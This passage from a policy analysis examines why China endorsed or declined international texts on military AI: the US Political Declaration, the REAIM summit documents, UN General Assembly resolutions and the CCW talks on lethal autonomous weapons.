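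Declining such texts also hurts China's reputation. After China rejected a summit document in Seoul in 2024, Fortune ran the headline *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). The document was a non-binding declaration, and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear weapons with Biden two months later. But the headline is poor evidence of an American plan to embarrass China, because an editor wrote it and South Korea hosted the summit.

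### The evidence against it

The declaration's measures apply to the United States as much as to anyone else. To follow them, the US Navy would have to test its ship-recognition software in fog and train its crews not to trust it too much. A country that wanted only to slow a rival would have little reason to accept the same duties.

However, the same duties could be harder for China to meet. The PLA is short of combat data and test standards, so rigorous testing might delay its systems more than American ones, and Chinese officials could reasonably worry about that. But the declaration lets each state decide what testing is "appropriate", which makes it a weak tool for holding any state back.

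The declaration's main ideas also predate the chip controls. The Pentagon issued a policy on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and ethical principles for AI in 2020. In the declaration, the United States mostly asks other militaries to adopt practices it had already set for its own. This fits both the official explanation that Washington wanted its standards to spread and the Chinese complaint that Washington expects others to accept standards it wrote alone.

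Washington changed the text when other countries objected. The first version referred to AI in nuclear command and control, and some governments thought this would legitimise nuclear weapons. According to Palayer and Bruun, the United States dropped the reference to gain wider support. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) records that the new endorsers in November 2023 included Libya and the Dominican Republic as well as close allies. Lifeboat Foundation's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new ‘responsible AI’ declaration* quotes Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, as saying the group was "not just the usual suspects".

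The best evidence against the containment argument may be that in 2025 a US administration determined to beat China at AI let the declaration's process stop while expanding the technology controls. If the declaration had been an important tool of containment, the administration should have kept using it. The rules and the controls turned out to be separate policies. By February 2026 Horowitz had left government, and he and Kahn were suggesting in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that the summits organised by middle powers take over some of the declaration's training and assistance work.

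Jin answers that Washington now rejects binding rules because they could erode its lead. But then both writing rules and refusing to write them are treated as proof of the same motive, and it is hard to see what the United States could do that would count against the charge. Lifting the chip controls might, but Washington could have reasons for keeping them that are unrelated to the declaration.

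### How far Chinese wording differs

China has accepted or proposed much of what the declaration contains. At The Hague it signed the host's more modest "call to action" on responsible military AI. Li Chijiang, a senior foreign ministry arms control official, told the summit in Spain that states should comply with international humanitarian law and keep weapon systems under human control. Jin had given the vagueness of "responsible use" as one reason for not signing in Spain. But four months later Shen told a UN meeting that "responsible military use" of AI mattered for humanity's common security, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

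The one real difference is that Li also called on countries to give up "the obsession with absolute military advantage" and protect the strategic balance. Chinese officials have consistently asked for this. In 2021 the arms control ambassador Li Song told a UN weapons review that great powers in particular should show restraint in developing AI weapons, the South China Morning Post reported. In March 2026 the defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin opposed using a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance", TRT World reported.

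The American declaration covers how a military builds, tests and uses AI, but sets no limit on how far ahead a country may get. The United States could follow all ten measures and still build a system that found most of China's mobile missile launchers. So a Chinese official who accepted the second-strike argument could object to the declaration's content, regardless of who wrote it.

### American suspicion of Chinese motives

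Many Americans, in turn, suspect that China wants rules that slow down other countries and that nobody can check. When the declaration was relaunched without China, analysts told Wang that Beijing was more interested in multilateral discussions than in limiting its own military options. To a sceptic, Li Song's demand for great-power restraint sounds like a request for the leading country to slow down. In March 2026 a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about American plans to use AI to probe Chinese power grids and other networks. A person familiar with the Pentagon's position had defended the plans as a response to China's "lack of guardrails".

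Ding and Jiang, writing from the Chinese side, concede that checking is difficult. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, adds in a reply to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that it is extremely hard to tell from outside whether a drone or satellite uses AI at all. The owner would worry that opening the software to inspection could allow spying and reveal weaknesses.

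Chinese replies vary in quality. The reply from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs was mostly a counter-accusation. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026) that the United States had long been the leading source of instability in cyberspace. Li Chijiang promised in Spain that China would stay out of an AI arms race and "maintain policy transparency". The transparency promise would address part of the American complaint if the PLA published its testing rules, but Li did not offer that in his statement.

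Sun Chenghao, who contributed to the same exchange as Kahl, accepts more of the American point. He writes that human control has to be "demonstrable", not just asserted by a government, because in many systems the person only gives formal approval. He proposes advance notice of deployments, reports after operations and joint crisis simulations. These measures would give American officers something to compare with China's promises, though they would not prove that China was following a rule.

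Jin's article, however, partly confirms the American suspicion. Jin says China is catching up quickly in military AI and needs room to develop and deploy it without unreasonable constraints, which is much the same explanation an American sceptic would give for China's refusal to sign. Jin attributes a similar motive to Washington and says both countries fear that the other would cheat. That fear applies to the American declaration too, since it has no means of verification, so the lack of verification is not by itself a sign of Chinese bad faith.

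### Objections to the text and to its author

China might stay out of the declaration because it objects to the terms or because the United States wrote them. Washington could address the first objection by revising the text, but not the second. China's record on similar documents gives some indication of which objection matters more.

At The Hague, China signed the Dutch text but did not join the American one. This suggests that China objected to who wrote the American text, although states that join it are also expected to do more, including provide information about how they carry it out, which a secretive military could object to.

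The November 2023 revision of the declaration is a cleaner comparison because Washington wrote both versions. It removed the nuclear reference, and China still did not join. The nuclear wording therefore cannot have been China's only objection to the declaration, even though Just Security gives similar wording as the main reason for China's refusal in Seoul a year later.

American support does not always deter China. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea had drafted and the United States supported. The resolution kept much of the spirit of the Seoul document but left out the reference to weapons of mass destruction. China was not among the seven states that voted against it or abstained. American absence does not guarantee Chinese support either. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) explains that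 the text in Spain had neither American endorsement nor a clause on human control of nuclear weapons. China declined that text as well.

The evidence suggests that China did not endorse the Political Declaration more because of its author and setting than because of its ten measures, most of which resemble what Chinese officials say. It does not show that Beijing rejects whatever Washington supports, or that Washington wrote the measures to contain China. China's refusal in Spain also suggests that by 2026 it had become more reluctant to sign such texts, whoever sponsored them.

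A short, jointly drafted text on testing military AI would better show whether China is willing to cooperate than another invitation to sign the declaration, because China could no longer object that the United States had written the rules. If China still refused, the more likely reason would be concern about what testing might reveal or how much it would slow the PLA down.

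## China at the three summits on responsible military AI

At each of the three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), China could endorse a text on military AI that Washington had not issued. The Netherlands and South Korea began the series. Governments that endorsed a summit's closing document stated their support publicly but took on no legal duty. China and the United States both endorsed the document in The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed the document and China declined. Neither country endorsed the document in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

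### The Hague, 2023

About 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended the summit in The Hague, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023). Sterling (2023), in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, reported that more than 60 governments endorsed the Call to Action. GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, published the following month, puts the number at 57, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia.

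Chinese scholars were already suspicious of the American role. Zhu and Su (2023) reviewed the summit for Tsinghua University in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*, a report on trends in governing AI safety. They wrote that Western countries were using "soft rules" to gain an advantage, and that American officials had come to The Hague to present their country as the model of responsible AI. They also objected to a Pentagon official's remark that neither China nor Russia had published its procedures for making military AI safe and reliable. They argued that the United States would naturally write such procedures first because it had more technology and combat experience.

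Zhu and Su were not speaking for the government, but their report appeared only five weeks after China endorsed the Call to Action. Suspicion of American motives evidently did not rule out endorsing a text the United States also supported.

### Seoul, 2024

South Korea organised the second summit with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain. Ninety-six governments sent representatives, according to Lee's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military*. Two days after the summit closed, the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) that 61 states supported the Blueprint for Action. Like China, India and Israel attended without signing, as Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) notes.

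Ma Shengkun, a deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese delegation. Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) reports that he urged the major powers in particular to be prudent, to respect other countries' security concerns and to prevent an arms race. He also recommended risk assessment and better training for personnel, both of which appear in some form in the Blueprint.

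China never gave an official reason for declining to endorse the Blueprint. The day after the summit, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning listed five Chinese principles: prudence and responsibility, AI for good, a people-centred approach, "agile governance" and multilateralism. The ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), contains only one question about the summit, from the Chinese broadcaster Dragon TV, which did not ask about the Blueprint. Global Times accused Reuters and other foreign media of having "hyped" China's decision but did not explain it either.

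### A Coruña, 2026

The organisers postponed the third summit from September 2025 to February 2026. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending had endorsed the Pathways to Action when the meeting closed on 5 February. RSIS counted 40 by 26 February. An undated list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names. Three of them, Britain, France and Pakistan, are nuclear-armed states.

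Even 45 is only a little over half of the attending countries, compared with nearly two-thirds in Seoul. Delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies made some governments reluctant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said others were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. China's refusal in A Coruña is therefore weaker evidence of a specifically Chinese objection than its refusal in Seoul.

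China still took part in the third summit. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua joined an American researcher and a retired Indian general on a panel about confidence-building measures and described the results of her centre's unofficial dialogue with Americans, according to CISS's *Xiao Qian Invited to Attend the Third REAIM Summit* (2026).

Li Chijiang, who held the same rank as Ma, led the official delegation. He presented China's position as "human-centered military artificial intelligence". *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, a Chinese government submission to the UN, had already used the phrase to introduce the same five principles that Mao Ning listed in 2024. In the submission, being human-centered means that humans bear final responsibility, that people control the relevant weapon systems, and that armed forces respect human dignity and rights. China's stated position thus barely changed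 between the two refusals.

In Geopolitechs's translation, Li promised that China would stay out of an AI arms race, and said in the same passage that it would advance the intelligentization of its forces (their adoption of AI) according to global military trends and its own security needs. He did not explain how an outsider could distinguish this from racing. If the PLA doubled its stock of autonomous drones, Beijing could call that a response to its security needs while Washington called it racing. The promise shows how China wants other governments to see its military build-up but does not limit it.

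### How the texts changed

| | The Hague, 2023 (China endorsed) | Seoul, 2024 (China declined) | A Coruña, 2026 (China declined) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Humans stay responsible and accountable for decisions; human oversight is important | Adds "appropriate" human involvement, including judgement and control over the use of force | AI that advises on decisions should support human judgement, not replace it; the degree of involvement depends on context |
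| Nuclear weapons | Nothing | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to a decision on nuclear use | Nothing |
| Testing | A warning that fielding AI without enough testing may cause harm | A commitment to discuss measures such as rigorous test protocols | A call to write testing requirements into policy, doctrine and procurement |

The wording on human control is unlikely to have deterred China. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' closing statement, *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026), stressed human control, but the phrase "human control" does not appear in the text that Spain's guests endorsed. Li's own formula, that relevant weapon systems must always remain under human control, is firmer than anything in that text, although the word "relevant" leaves China free to decide which systems it means.

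The clause on human control of nuclear weapons in the *REAIM Blueprint for Action* (2024) covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use them. "Informing" could include the software that interprets radar signals or satellite images before a leader decides. Two months later, Xi and Biden affirmed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China could therefore accept their narrower statement and object to the broader clause without contradicting itself.

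The provisions on testing changed the most. The *REAIM Call to Action* (2023) warns against adopting AI prematurely, but the same sentence warns that adopting it too late may put a military at a disadvantage. Endorsing states did not promise in it to test anything. The Seoul text committed its endorsers to further talks about testing and many other safeguards.

The *REAIM Pathways to Action* (2026) is much more specific. It recommends that militaries limit each system to the uses for which they have tested it. A navy that had tested its ship-recognition system only on the open ocean would have to test it again before relying on it in a crowded strait. Other recommendations include keeping records of incidents, exchanging information on how each country assesses risk, holding joint table-top exercises, considering arrangements for communicating in a crisis, and exploring visits to one another's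 facilities. The international measures are voluntary, and several apply only where "consistent with national security". Still, they go well beyond the shared principles of The Hague, and some would bring Chinese officers into contact with foreign ones.

### Why China stopped endorsing

No single explanation fits all three decisions well. China's wish to keep its freedom to develop military AI comes closest, but it doesn't fully explain its decision in Seoul without the nuclear clause.

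#### The nuclear clause

Just Security names the nuclear clause as China's main objection in Seoul. Ma and Mao do not mention the clause in their published remarks, so this explanation rests on outside analysis. It fits the first two summits well, because China endorsed the first summit's text, which had no nuclear clause, and declined the Seoul text, which had one.

The clause was probably not China's only objection, because China still did not endorse the A Coruña text, which omitted it. RSIS suggests that the omission was unsurprising, since nuclear-armed states do not want others to set conditions on how they use their arsenals. However, the United States had accepted the clause in Seoul, so that reluctance is not constant.

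The Pathways to Action describes itself as a step towards putting the principles of both earlier documents into practice, and it encourages states to publicise the Blueprint's principles at home. A cautious Chinese official might still have concluded that endorsing it meant indirectly accepting the nuclear clause. But no Chinese official or commentator is known to have given this reason, and Britain and France would have faced the same question.

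#### Vague principles and early movers

Jin Liang of Beijing Daily gives the fullest Chinese explanation of China's refusal in Spain. Jin objects that the text leaves "responsible use" vague and has no mechanism to offset the advantages of countries that developed the technology first. Jin argues that this could entrench Western "technological hegemony" and restrict developing countries.

Jin does not explain how vague principles would favour early movers. Perhaps countries with working systems and written procedures could call their existing practices "responsible" and then judge latecomers by that standard. Zhu and Su had a similar worry in 2023.

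But the text China endorsed in The Hague was vaguer than the one it declined in Spain. The Hague text used "responsible" throughout, and it had no mechanism for balancing technological advantages either. The Spanish text at least recommended technology cooperation that recognised "existing asymmetries" between countries. So Jin's complaint describes a real Chinese concern but does not explain why China changed its answer.

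Jin also argues that the text lacks practical binding force and that China must avoid being constrained by unreasonable rules. These claims are compatible only if the constraint is political. If China endorsed the text, it would face no legal penalty for ignoring it, but its rivals could cite it whenever a Chinese weapon failed.

#### The hosts' ties to Washington

The Netherlands, South Korea and Spain, which hosted the three summits, are all American allies. China endorsed the 2023 summit's outcome document even though the host was an American ally, so the hosts' alliances alone cannot explain why it did not endorse the later ones.

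The Seoul text gave China more reason to suspect American influence. It acknowledged the US-led Political Declaration by name, along with several other initiatives, and its nuclear clause resembled wording that Washington had dropped from that declaration. It also called for controls to keep "irresponsible actors" from acquiring harmful military AI. Chinese officials who saw American chip controls as containment might have read this as support for those controls, even though the same paragraph protected access to AI for civilian purposes.

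The American withdrawal in 2026 makes the containment explanation much harder to defend. The United States did not drive the discussions in A Coruña and did not endorse the result. If China had mainly objected to American leadership, the Spanish text should have been easier to accept than the one in Seoul. China could even have endorsed it and drawn attention to the American refusal. American allies still ran the meeting and built on the Seoul text, so China may have objected to Western leadership in general. But that is a broader argument than the original one, and it still doesn't explain China's endorsement in The Hague.

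The American refusal probably made it easier for China to stay out. Headlines singled out China after Seoul but named both countries after A Coruña. China also had less reason to accept limits that its main rival had declined. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments as caught in a "prisoner's dilemma", and Jin used the same comparison. All sides would be safer if everyone showed restraint, but each fears falling behind if it alone holds back. The dilemma helps to explain The Hague, where both powers endorsed, and A Coruña, where neither did, but not Seoul, where China declined although the United States had endorsed.

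#### Freedom to develop

The other reason Jin gave was that China needs room to develop and deploy military AI. On this view, China endorsed the Call to Action because it didn't have to give anything up, and became less willing to endorse later documents as they grew more specific. Afina's remark about unease over concrete policies supports this, although she was speaking of governments in general.

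The Seoul summit fits this explanation less well, because states endorsing the Blueprint promised little more than further discussion of testing and agreed that work on responsible AI need not hamper research and development. Apart from the nuclear clause, little in it would have restricted what the PLA was building. The clause may have mattered because it concerned the systems China is most secretive about.

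China therefore most likely had several motives. In Seoul, it probably objected to the nuclear clause. In A Coruña, it faced a more detailed list of military practices, and it had much less to lose by refusing because the United States had refused. This is an inference from three decisions and very little official explanation. The wish to develop military AI freely is also so general a motive that it could explain almost any refusal.

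Hostility to the summits' founders, the Netherlands and South Korea, is a less likely motive. In December 2025 the two countries put a second resolution on military AI to the UN General Assembly, and China neither opposed it nor abstained. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026), a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook, lists the United States among the five states that voted against it.

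## Why China takes military AI to the United Nations

At The Hague in 2023, China recommended that countries make rules on military AI at the United Nations, and its officials have repeated this since. The UN has two main forums for such work, with different rules and subjects.

### Two forums with different rules

The older talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 member states add rules through protocols, such as the one that bans blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so any government can block a proposal. The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts discusses lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). UN guidance describes autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, according to Jurist's *UN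 arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). In 2023 the member states told the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, and left open whether the instrument would be binding.

At the General Assembly in New York, the First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on draft resolutions in the autumn, and the full Assembly votes again later. No state has a veto, but the resolutions do not oblige anyone to change a weapon. The Assembly took up military AI only in 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. Its debate covers weapons and other military uses of AI, including software that supports commanders' decisions.

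If ship-recognition software mistakes a ferry for a warship, and a crew member sees the wrong label and decides to fire, the software has not attacked anything by itself. Rules on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) would therefore probably not apply to it, but the General Assembly's debate on military AI would cover it.

### What China has proposed

China set out its general position in December 2021, in a paper on regulating military AI for the Sixth Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In it, China warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation", weaken trust and escalate conflicts (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Presenting the paper, Ambassador Li Song added that China opposed using AI to undermine other countries' "sovereignty and territorial security", the South China Morning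 Post reported. China regards Taiwan as its territory, so it could also use that principle to object to American plans for defending the island.

China made its most specific proposal eight months later, in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). It proposed to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. It wanted developers and users of acceptable weapons to have systematic training, and it supported exchanges between countries on reducing risks, through case studies, scenario workshops and comparisons of practice. This is fairly close to the exchange of testing policy that some Americans have suggested. But China did not name an agency that would take part, and it wanted each country to decide on its own safety measures.

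China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and 2025 arms control white paper both call for human control, but China still uses its 2022 definition of an unacceptable weapon.

In October 2025, China's delegation told the First Committee that it supported negotiating a binding instrument on LAWS "when the conditions are mature", according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025). It said states should first agree on how to define LAWS and what the rules would cover. A month later, in its *Working paper* (2025) for the CCW, China called the convention the "most appropriate forum" and hoped for substantive progress "as soon as possible". China can hold both positions because it has never set a date or said who would decide that conditions were mature.

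### Which autonomous weapons China calls unacceptable

China's 2022 paper lists five basic traits of an unacceptable weapon. A loitering munition, a drone that circles an area until it finds a target and then dives into it, shows how they apply. Suppose a navy launches one to destroy enemy radars, an operator can recall it until the last moment, and its software does not change during the flight. The last column shows the same munition without a recall link.

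| Trait | China's condition | Can be recalled | Cannot be recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Carries enough explosive, and the means, to kill | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | No | Yes |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | No | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | Kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No | No |
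| Evolution | Learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No | No |

China suggested a legal ban, modelled on the protocol against blinding lasers, on weapons with all five traits. The ban would not cover the recallable munition, which has one of the traits, or the version without a recall link, which has three. If that version also attacked every vehicle it saw, it would have four traits and still be legal under the ban. The ban would apply only if the weapon also learned in unexpected ways, and few commanders would want to buy a weapon like that.

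China also wrote that the traits of unacceptable weapons are "not limited to" these five. If a weapon must have every trait to be banned, adding traits would make the ban narrower, even though a longer list may look stricter.

China considers a weapon outside the ban acceptable only if it is reliable, it always stays under human control, and people can suspend it at any time. It must also comply with humanitarian law, which requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. The recallable munition could qualify, but the navy would have to establish through test and evaluation that the munition can tell a military radar from a civilian one and that the recall signal gets through when an enemy jams the radio.

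The munition without a recall link cannot qualify as acceptable because nobody can suspend it. It is therefore neither acceptable nor unacceptable, and China's paper has no rule for weapons in between. As written, China's standard for acceptable weapons is quite demanding. The proposal's weakness is that it would make only the five-trait ban international law and leave each country to apply the more demanding standard to itself.

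### How China and the United States have voted

The UN General Assembly has passed a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems every year since 2023 and one on military AI every year since 2024. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) is the third on these weapons. In the same session, the Assembly passed *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), on nuclear command, control and communications. China is not among the states that the United Nations listed as opposing the 2025 military AI resolution or abstaining, so it either voted in favour or did not vote.

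| Resolution | For–against–abstaining | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, 79/239 (December 2024) | 7 states against or abstaining | Neither opposed nor abstained | In favour |
| LAWS, 80/57 (December 2025) | 164–6–7 | Abstained in committee | Against in committee |
| Military AI, 80/58 (December 2025) | 167–5–5 | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against |
| AI in nuclear command, 80/23 (December 2025) | 118–9–44 | Opposed or abstained | Against in committee |

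Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum reports the committee votes on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in the Lieber Institute article *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). Klare (2025) reported the American vote on the nuclear command resolution in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, and RSIS noted that every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained.

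China seems to have gone along with resolutions that arranged discussions and withheld support from those that asked for more. Resolution 80/58 mainly arranged three days of informal talks. The LAWS resolution pressed the Geneva group to complete the elements of an instrument in time for the CCW's review conference in November 2026. Resolution 80/23 demanded human control and oversight over the "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons", which is much broader than control over the decision to use them.

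China refused to endorse the Seoul summit's document, which had a broad nuclear clause. It also did not support UN resolution 80/23, which had similarly broad wording, so its objection in Seoul was probably not just to the hosts or the setting. Although China prefers the UN as a forum, it does not support every text produced there.

Between 2024 and 2025, the American position on military AI changed more than the Chinese one. By these votes alone, China was more cooperative than the United States in 2025, though it gave up very little by supporting three days of talks.

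### The Geneva meetings of 2026

At the informal talks in June 2026, Ambassador Shen Jian said the military use of AI had become an "irreversible trend", according to Fudan University. China evidently does not expect anyone to give the technology up. Shen asked for a consensus-based framework that includes every country, and said the UN should play an "appropriate role", which he did not define. The summary of his statement contains no proposal on testing.

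The CCW's expert group held its last session under the 2023 mandate from 31 August to 4 September. The Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, had to find wording that none of the 128 states would block. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 3 September, records that he removed one paragraph because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while others feared that "should" would weaken existing law. The American delegate thought the draft was a robust enough basis for further work but wanted to check its legal wording.

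The group adopted its report the next day. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The agreed elements describe what a LAWS is, affirm that humanitarian law applies, and require human judgement and control to ensure compliance. They also include measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. These measures are based on a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. A military could hardly meet that requirement without testing the weapon in those circumstances.

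The group worked by consensus, and neither China nor the United States blocked this text. It doesn't bind them, and each can choose its own tests. Still, in the same year that both countries declined a summit document recommending better testing, they accepted a UN text that implies it. This is some evidence that China will accept general safety requirements for weapons when its diplomats have negotiated the wording.

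The following week the member states met to prepare for the review conference, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria said that a few delegations, which it did not name, had made fundamental changes to the report at the last minute, and it called for a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. China gave a statement of only a few sentences, which either Austria or Russia could have agreed with. It welcomed the report, supported the "continuous development of rules" under the convention, and hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate" reached by consensus.

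The review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, although campaigners had counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding one or were open to it. The expert group will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the member states will then decide whether to make it binding. Jurist names the United States and Russia among the major military powers that prevented a negotiating mandate, and Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to Russian opposition. Because those two powers were opposed, China could keep supporting a treaty in principle without having to block negotiations or take part in them.

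### Why the UN suits China

#### Equal standing

Chinese officials give equality as a reason. In its October 2025 statement, China put "sovereign equality" first among its proposals for conventional arms control and asked for equal participation by all countries. For military AI, equal participation gives China a practical chance to shape the text. The United States published its Political Declaration as a finished text that China could only accept or decline. In Geneva, Chinese delegates can argue over every paragraph, and the chairman was still changing the 2026 report a day before its adoption.

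#### Support from developing countries

China also asks for a stronger voice for developing countries and spends money on their participation. China and five other countries helped pay for ten delegates to attend the expert group in August 2026, according to the chairman's opening remarks. China says it has helped more than 40 countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America clear mines. Such help presumably earns goodwill, and developing countries have far more votes in the Assembly than in a group of American allies.

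But many developing countries want stricter rules on LAWS than China does. In 2023 Nigeria, the Philippines, Peru and others proposed a protocol to ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, whether or not the weapons have the other traits China specifies. Brazil, Mexico and Panama were among the seven states that led the campaign for a binding protocol in November 2026. China's usual partners are closer to Austria's position on LAWS than to China's. Developing countries' support may explain why China likes the UN in general, but not why it is cautious about LAWS.

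#### Protection by consensus

The consensus rule explains that caution better. Under this rule, no majority can adopt a CCW protocol that China opposes, so China does not have to choose between signing a treaty it dislikes and staying outside it. In September 2026, China asked for consensus-based negotiations and a mutually acceptable result, which supports this explanation.

Other countries share China's preference for the CCW. At the same meeting, Russia called it the best possible platform, and Britain called it "uniquely suited" to the work. States that build advanced weapons generally prefer a forum where they cannot be outvoted.

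#### Distance from American-led groups

Chinese writers who see American rules as a form of containment have an obvious reason to prefer the UN, but China's own decisions are mixed evidence of such a preference. China let the Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI pass in December 2025, but two months later it declined to endorse the document from the summit series that the same two countries had founded. The UN setting may explain the difference, but the content could explain it just as well, because the resolution mostly arranged talks while the summit document recommended detailed military practices.

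The consensus rule is therefore the most convincing reason why China prefers to discuss LAWS in the CCW. For military AI in general, equal standing is a more convincing reason than consensus, because China has also gone along with the General Assembly's work on the subject, even though it has no veto there.

### The charge that the forum is slow and the ban is narrow

Mako argues that China's approach lets it sound humane while giving up little. He writes that China has drawn a "remarkably narrow line" by requiring all five traits at once, which leaves out many weapons it is developing itself. Such weapons could still fail to tell civilians from soldiers in a crowded area, and the more a commander relies on them, the harder it is to say who is responsible for a mistake. He adds that consensus tends to reduce every proposal to what the least willing state will accept.

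The two parts of his criticism reinforce each other. China wants states to agree on a definition before they negotiate a treaty, but its own definition is too narrow for many of them to accept. That condition may never be met, and China would not have to oppose negotiations openly.

Chinese delegates interviewed for *China's position on autonomous weapons* did not consider the definition narrow. They expected rapid progress to soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. On this view, China would be banning weapons that pose a real danger before anyone had built them, as states did with blinding lasers.

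The reply addresses only part of the problem. Weapons without human oversight may well be close, but oversight concerns only the autonomy and termination traits. A fully autonomous American drone that hunted only tanks and could not learn would still escape the ban, even though it is the kind of weapon the delegates said they feared. A broader definition would do more to restrain American weapons, so China's decision to keep the narrow one suggests that it values its own freedom to build such weapons more than restraining American ones.

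The criticism of the forum is weaker. The CCW is slow, but it includes the countries that build most of the weapons, and a faster treaty without China, Russia and the United States would not limit their arsenals. The Geneva group also agreed on a text in 2026, after Mako had predicted only small changes. A quicker forum would not have produced a binding agreement between China and the United States, because the United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty in November.

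The drafting in 2027 and 2028 will give China a chance to answer its critics. It could agree that a weapon nobody can stop is unacceptable, whatever its other traits. China already says that people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time, so agreeing would turn its own standard into a rule. If it refused, Mako's explanation would look considerably stronger.

Some people on the Chinese side do not want to wait for the UN. In *‘Machine warfare is coming’*, Yang reported on a lecture at Tsinghua University by Robin Geiss, director of the UN's disarmament research institute. Geiss thought a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now, and wanted China and the United States to discuss a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, said at the event that the two countries, as the dominant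 AI powers, should lead the rule-making without waiting for Europe. His view fits poorly with the official emphasis on equal participation, and he no longer speaks for the PLA. Still, two militaries could probably compare testing procedures more easily than 128 delegations could.

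## The suspensions of military and arms control talks over Taiwan

To compare testing procedures regularly, the two militaries would need talks that survived political disputes. China has broken off official talks with the United States over Taiwan twice since 2022. In August 2022 it cancelled three military channels after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because the United States kept selling weapons to Taiwan. The military channels reopened within about two years, but the arms control talks had not resumed by early December 2026.

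### August 2022: the Pelosi visit

Pelosi visited Taipei on 2 and 3 August 2022. No American politician of her rank had gone there since Speaker Newt Gingrich in 1997. *The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* (Shattuck, 2026) describes China's reaction to Gingrich's visit as mild. After Pelosi's visit, the PLA fired missiles over Taiwan and began crossing the median line of the Taiwan Strait almost every day, ending a tacit arrangement that had kept the two sides' forces apart for decades.

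*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists eight measures that China announced on 5 August. China was "canceling" three military channels and "suspending" cooperation in five civilian areas: climate change, narcotics, transnational crime, legal assistance in criminal cases and the return of illegal immigrants. The ministry did not explain how cancelling differed from suspending, and the difference mattered little because the cancelled talks also resumed.

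| Cancelled channel | Who talks | Resumed | Months after the cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Defence policy officials | January 2024 | 17 |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) meetings | Officers who review encounters at sea and in the air | April 2024 | 20 |
| Theater Commanders Talk | Commanders of each side's regional forces | September 2024 | 25 |

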